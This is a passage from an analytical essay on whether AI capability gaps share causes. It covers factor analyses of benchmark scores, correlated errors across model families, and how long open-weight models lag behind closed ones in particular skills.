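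*Principal component analysis*, a close relative of factor analysis, combines scores into weighted sums that capture as much variation as possible. Unlike factor analysis, it doesn't account separately for errors specific to one test. Ruan and colleagues applied it to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing. The analysis also couldn't detect a weakness that none of the ten benchmarks covers.

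### Size, release date and scale

A general factor can appear even when skills have nothing in common except that they improve over time. Suppose release date explains 60% of the variance in each of six otherwise unrelated skills. Any two will then correlate at 0.6, and the first principal component will explain (1 + 5 × 0.6)/6 = 67% of the variance. Epoch AI gives the same warning in a comparison of benchmark correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

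*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) checked how much of the general factor comes from release date. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Subtracting a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark lowered this to 77%. Release date therefore doesn't explain the whole factor, though a straight line may not remove all its influence. Some of what remains may also reflect richer developers investing in all five skills at once.

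Training compute has a similar effect. Ruan and colleagues found that within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In Kearns's data, controlling for model size lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

The scale used for the scores can also change how many large factors an analysis finds. In Kearns's ordinary factor analysis of accuracy scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, and built a statistical model that included size as an input and put the scores on a log-odds scale corrected for guessing. The two largest factors then accounted for 41% and 36%. The figures were nearly the same, 41% and 37%, on that scale without size as an input, so the dominant factor seems to have split because of the change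 of scale rather than the inclusion of size.

### The Claude dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after accounting for general capability. It used the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, keeping only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component, general capability, explained about half the variance. The second gave positive weights to agent tasks such as computer use, and negative weights to two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. Claude models had the five highest scores on this second component, and OpenAI models had the five lowest.

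This second component resembles the shared deficit in the first worked table and has the same ambiguity. Claude models could have been weak at vision and advanced maths for their general level, or unusually good at agentic tasks. The evidence for the component is also weak. It was only slightly larger than the corresponding component in random data. The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which can make shared patterns look stronger. Five related Claude models are also much weaker evidence than five independent models.

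Epoch AI uses the result to ask whether the general component is *deep* or *contingent*. If it is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. If it is contingent, developers improve many unrelated abilities separately, and scores rise together because customers want all those abilities. Both explanations would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI considers the Claude dimension slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced maths.

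The question of whether the general component is deep or contingent is close to the dispute over jaggedness. If it is deep, weak skills should improve without special attention, as the vanishing version requires, but if it is contingent, they will improve only while developers keep working on each one. Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that they haven't been trained on, to see whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

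Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general intelligence explains why test scores correlate. Godfrey Thomson replied that the scores could correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of processes. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test depends equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills and correlate at about 0.5. A large set of such tests would have a general factor explaining about half the variance, even though there are 100 causes and no general ability. Repairing one skill would barely change any score, so the repair test can help distinguish many overlapping causes from a few shared ones.

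| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First component nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Principal components | First component about 50% |
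| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | Factor analysis | 72% of shared variance, or 41% and 36% with log-odds and size |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, since they come from different tests and methods.

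### Too few models and too many relatives

The number of models limits how many factors an analysis can find. With six models, five factors always explain all the variation left after subtracting each item's average, even if the table has 1,000 items with 1,000 separate causes of failure. A claim that a few factors explain most failures therefore means little without knowing how much the same number of factors explains in shuffled data.

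In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer interprets the fall as growing specialisation but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. The later figure is hard to interpret because the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance even if four models had random scores on four tests. Strong models had also come close to the maximum on some of the tests, so the remaining differences between their scores on those tests were mostly noise.

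Krakauer also reports that the average correlation between the five benchmarks was −0.24 after removing the general component, and takes this as a sign of trade-offs between groups of abilities. However, the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it forces the average to about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, much as in the worked tables. Two positive correlations are more interesting, one between competition maths and PhD-level science questions and the other between school maths and coding. But the first fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next.

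Adding more models helps less if they are closely related. Kearns's models come from a leaderboard with only 64 distinct architectures. If the 4,395 models were split evenly among those architectures, and models with the same architecture correlated at 0.5, they would provide only about as much information as 126 independent models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Their results were similar in two larger samples, which is reassuring, but their last filter compared models' names and sizes, so it could miss closely related models with different names.

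Testers who have too few models to compare could study the test items instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses rubrics and language-model annotators to rate what test items demand, and builds ability profiles of models on the same scales. With many items, a tester can then check whether one model's failures increase with a particular demand, such as tracking overlapping objects. Testers can still miss a cause that nobody has thought of, because they have to name a demand before they can rate items for it.

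When failures are rare, as they often are in tests of easy tasks, factor analysis of single pass-or-fail results can also group items by how often models fail them rather than by cause. Suppose models fail one item 2% of the time and another 10% of the time, and whenever a model fails the first, it also fails the second. The correlation between the two is still only 0.43, because most failures on the second item occur without a failure on the first. Using failure rates from repeated attempts and an item response model reduces this problem.

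### Reading clustered and scattered failures

If a cluster of visual failures passes both the prediction test and the repair test, at least in a few models, the cause could still be either a removable bottleneck or a limit of the architecture that the repair only partly overcame. To tell which, the tester follows the cluster over several releases, along with unrelated failures that were equally severe at the start. If the whole cluster disappears soon after developers start working on it, the cause was a bottleneck. If the cluster persists despite that work while the unrelated failures disappear, the case for an architectural limit gets stronger with each generation.

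Researchers can also test for a shared cause within a single model family by checking whether the suspected failures disappear in the same release. Suppose 40% of unrelated failures disappear in a given release. If ten failures in the suspected cluster disappeared independently at the same rate, nine or more of them would disappear in that release only about once in 600 times. If that happens, they probably have something in common, though the developer might also have trained on all ten. If the counting failures disappear and the path-following ones remain, the cluster had at least two causes.

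The tester first checks whether scattered failures are noise by calculating the leftovers separately for two sets of attempts, such as the first 10 and the last 10. If the same model does unusually badly on the same items in both sets, the gaps are real and each has its own cause. If the leftovers don't match, they are mostly due to chance.

In either case, the scattered failures could reflect an error rate that is shrinking towards zero, or there could always be more odd gaps to find. The effort needed to find failures distinguishes these possibilities, because it should rise with each generation of models if the error rate is shrinking and stay roughly level if the gaps never run out.

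A small study can also make clustered failures look scattered. With six models, the correlation between two items has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for testing many pairs of items. With 30 independent models, 0.36 is enough.

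## Checking whether the same gaps close across model families

When a gap closes in one family, the cause could be general progress or something that one developer did. Checking other developers' models can help distinguish the two. If the gap closes in every family even though some developers didn't work on it, general progress is the best explanation. If it closes in only one, that developer probably found a fix or a better method. If it stays open in all of them, the models may share a limit.

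One model closing a gap can be more informative than many models failing to close it. If a model reliably passes sealed variants of a task, then models of its general type can do that task. If every model fails, they may all be incapable of it, but developers may also have neglected the task, or the test may be faulty.

### Running the comparison

The tester gives every family the same sealed items and applies the same closure threshold. Every family has to fail each item consistently at the start, or some families will begin with gaps already closed.

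Some developers are behind in general, so a model needs to be compared with others of similar general ability, not only with those released at the same time. In April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an *open-weight* model (anyone can download its parameters). It scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, released the same month, score 156.2 and 158.2. Kimi may fail items that those two pass just because it is a weaker model. GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9, November 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (150.9, December 2025) are older but score about the same as Kimi. If Kimi fails items that all three pass, it probably has a particular weakness. The match is rough, since the uncertainty range for Kimi's score is 148 to 159.

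Matching on both date and ability also helps identify why a gap closed. Suppose a gap closes in each family when its models reach about 150 points. GPT, Claude and Kimi reached that score at different times between August 2025 and April 2026, so general ability would be the natural explanation. If the gap instead closes in every family within the same two months, whatever the models' scores, the cause is more likely a new public dataset or a widely copied method.

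It is fairly easy to give every model the same tools. Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* describes Epoch AI's furniture test, in which models look for mistakes in photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. Every model gets the manual, a zoom tool and a Python interpreter. Reasoning effort is harder to equalise, because one developer's "high" setting may use far more computing than another's. A tester can cap the cost per item and also report each model's score at its best setting without the cap.

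Some models can't take every test. According to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺*, a Chinese news report on the furniture test, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 don't yet accept images. The tester should record their visual items as untested, because counting them as failures would make visual gaps look more widely shared than anyone has shown.

The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* uses a method that would also work well for measuring the lag between families. On each of 17 benchmarks, it measures the time from when the first closed model passes a threshold score to when the first open-weight model does. For a capability gap, this would be the time from when the first family closes the gap to when each of the others does.

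The post dates each lag by when the follower caught up. Dating lags by when the leader passed would bias the latest figures downward, because a lag that began recently can have ended only if it was short. Luck also partly determines which model passes first, and a developer whose models get more tests has more chances to be first, so every model family needs the same number of attempts.

We can compare two model families by counting the pairs of gaps that both close in the same order. Eight gaps make 28 pairs. If the order matches in 23 of them, a match at least that close would occur by chance only about once in 64 tries. Gaps that close in the same release have no order, so a family with few releases provides fewer usable pairs.

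### Three families and 20 gaps

Suppose three families start with the same 20 gaps and each has closed 10 of them. If the families close gaps independently of one another, the chance that all three have closed a given gap is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The tester should expect 20/8 = 2.5 gaps closed by all three and another 2.5 closed by none.

| Gap closed by | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
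| All three families | 2.5 | 8 |
| Exactly two | 7.5 | 2 |
| Exactly one | 7.5 | 2 |
| None | 2.5 | 8 |

If the three families closed gaps independently, they would have the same outcome on 16 or more gaps only about once in a million tries, so their results almost certainly have common causes. Eight matches, with all three families closing 4 gaps and none closing another 4, would be much weaker evidence, because at least that many would occur by chance about one time in ten.

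A common cause can simply be that some gaps are easier to close than others. Suppose the developers work entirely separately, but 10 of the gaps each have a 90% chance of closing in any family and the other 10 each have a 10% chance. The expected number of gaps closed by all three families is 10 × 0.9³ + 10 × 0.1³ ≈ 7.3, and the expected number closed by none is the same. Both are close to the observed 8 in each case, without any copying or coordination. This doesn't explain why the same 10 gaps are hard for every developer.

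The tester can look for an answer by checking what the unclosed gaps have in common. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four language models on ten features of 300 writing systems and listed the 172 items that all four got wrong. It then divided each feature's share of those errors by its share of all the items. In the example, suppose 5 of the 20 gaps involve counting and all 5 are among the 8 that no family has closed. Counting's share of the unclosed gaps divided by its share of all the gaps is (5/8)/(5/20) = 2.5, and a random choice of 8 gaps would include all 5 only about once in 280 tries. Counting would then be a good candidate for a shared limit, once the tester has checked that the answer keys are correct.

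### How many independent cases there are

Three families that resemble each other provide less evidence than three unrelated ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

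In the worked example, two families agree about a gap when both have closed it or both have left it open. They do so for an average of 17.3 of the 20 gaps, or 86.7%, compared with 50% by chance, so k = (0.867 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.73. Because each family has closed exactly half the gaps, k is the same as the ordinary correlation r. The standard formula for the number of independent cases among n correlated ones is

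n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.73) ≈ 1.2. The three families are worth little more than one.

Real models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would also tempt people.

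Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap only slightly. In the regressions by Kim and colleagues, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

Models with different brand names aren't necessarily different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A tester should calculate this rate of agreement for every pair of models before counting the two as separate families.

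Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, with similarity rising strongly as accuracy rose. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group from other developers. Their measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probabilities a model gives to each option. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise in similarity. If the trend has continued since early 2025, the leading models are the least independent of one another, and they are the ones a tester most wants to compare.

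Other kinds of task give similar estimates. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models from eight families that answer questions about pictures. Their results on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. At 0.53, three families count as about 1.5 independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.591. Thirty such answers count as 1.65 independent ones, and adding more would never raise the total above 1/0.591 ≈ 1.7. In this study, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

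These studies measure errors at a single point in time, and models could close the same gaps more or less often than they make the same errors. The studies are still a good reason not to treat 25 models as 25 independent pieces of evidence.

### Why the families are so alike

Model families share much of their training data, so details that web captions leave out are missing for every model trained on those captions. Developers may also train on the answers of each other's models, which is called distillation. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports allegations that Chinese developers do this with American models.

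Methods also spread quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Just over four months later, DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same benchmark thresholds.

Public benchmarks give every developer the same targets. According to the LessWrong post, open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which suggests that the developers of open-weight models worked towards the public tests. A gap measured by a well-known benchmark can therefore close in every model family without general progress, even if developers don't coordinate. If a gap that nobody had publicised closed across families, that would be stronger evidence of general progress than if a publicised one, such as clock reading, did.

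### Which weaknesses the families share

The clearest shared weakness in 2026 is in understanding scenes. Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian built Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test with 522 questions about pictures and video clips, such as whether a car will fit between parked cars or who in a room has unspoken authority. According to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report, people scored 93.1%, while the median for the 25 models tested was 30.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, so every model family tested trailed people by at least 39.5 percentage points.

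Scale Labs attributes 94% of the wrong answers to missed visual details and concludes that more reasoning can't make up for architectural limits in vision. The agreement among 25 models is weak evidence that the limits are architectural, because shared training data would produce the same result. But the finding fits the slow visual progress of both the Gemini and OpenAI models on the AIQ Benchmark, and the large share of picture errors on Humanity's First Exam.

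Models from three developers show the same strengths and weaknesses in controlling a robot. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write code to steer a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse and none put any laundry into the washing machine. Grasping was the persistent problem, and the models placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

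The robot's software could be part of that problem, since every model used the same simulated hands and balance controller. Laurente-Ticong also describes a small experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with a modified version. When every family fails in the same test setup, the tester should change the setup before concluding that the models are at fault.

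Models from two developers have narrowed a visual gap on Epoch AI's furniture test. IT之家 reports that the best score rose from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and that Claude Fable 5.1 reached 70%. The test has only 60 photographs, so the difference between 70% and 80% could be due to chance. The large gains at both developers within ten months are some evidence against a fixed limit on this kind of visual reasoning.

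Models with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses. Xataka reports that Gemini and Qwen models tended to find mistakes in correctly built furniture, while earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models tended to approve furniture with mistakes in it. Fixing one problem could make the other worse. An overall score combines the two, so testers need to record separately whether the gap has closed for correct and incorrect assemblies.

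The order in which families improve seems to depend on the skill. Three developers have held the lead on ClockBench at different times, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came last there, did well on the car-wash question. These results, like the Claude dimension in Epoch AI's data, fit turnover better than one sequence that every family follows, but the scores come from separate tests. Confirming the pattern would require knowing when each family closed the gaps on the same sealed items.

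### How long the laggards take

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in overall ability is a useful baseline for comparing lags in single skills. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. A tester who used the strict rule for one skill and the looser one for overall ability would find two extra months of lag solely because the rules differed.

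The lag also depends on the day of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because 29 more days had passed, though neither model had changed.

For particular skills, the lag is often longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a February model on short hacking tasks and a November 2025 model on long ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor on Epoch AI's hacking index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted trends to METR's time horizons and estimated a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

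| Skill | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the strict rule | Epoch AI |
| Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release | Raschka |
| Software tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 | Tom's Hardware |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Long hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 7 | AISI |
| Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry |
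| Checking furniture | Kimi K3 | About 7 | IT之家 |

The furniture figure is the most relevant to jaggedness because Kimi K3 was only about 4.4 months behind in overall ability, so its visual reasoning lagged by about two and a half months more than its general level would suggest. That difference is uncertain because the test used only 60 photographs. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla's report found that open-weight models nearly match closed ones in coding and general knowledge but are still behind in reasoning, finding information in long texts and complex agent work.

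Lagging model families have therefore needed months, not years, to reach a leading family's level. This gives some support to the view that the gaps are temporary, but only for skills in which a leader has made progress, since otherwise there is no lag to measure. Short lags may also reflect copying, which would spread a targeted fix as quickly as a general improvement.

Lags between the leading closed developers should be shorter still. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports that the top place on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and that leaders held it for a median of about seven weeks. If one leading family closes a gap and another still has it a year later, a difference in general ability is unlikely to be the reason.

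### Models built differently

The most informative comparison would add a system with a different design or different training data, though changing the design alone may not be enough. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, might not make models' errors much more diverse. This is weak evidence that shared data matter more than shared design.

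Specialised robot models differ more. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* compares them with GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised models were better at precision but worse when the meaning of the task varied. So clumsiness is not a fixed property of AI systems, even if every large language model turns out to be clumsy. A new kind of system may also fail at things that language models have long been able to do.

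Agreement among today's model families is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Suppose all the current families together provide only as much evidence as two independent designs, and both fail a task. At 95% confidence, that is still compatible with up to 78% of possible designs succeeding, because two random failures would then occur 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats today's families as a random sample of possible designs, when their developers have mostly followed whatever already worked. Anyone who predicts lasting unevenness from gaps that all the families share is also predicting that developers will keep building models in much the same way.
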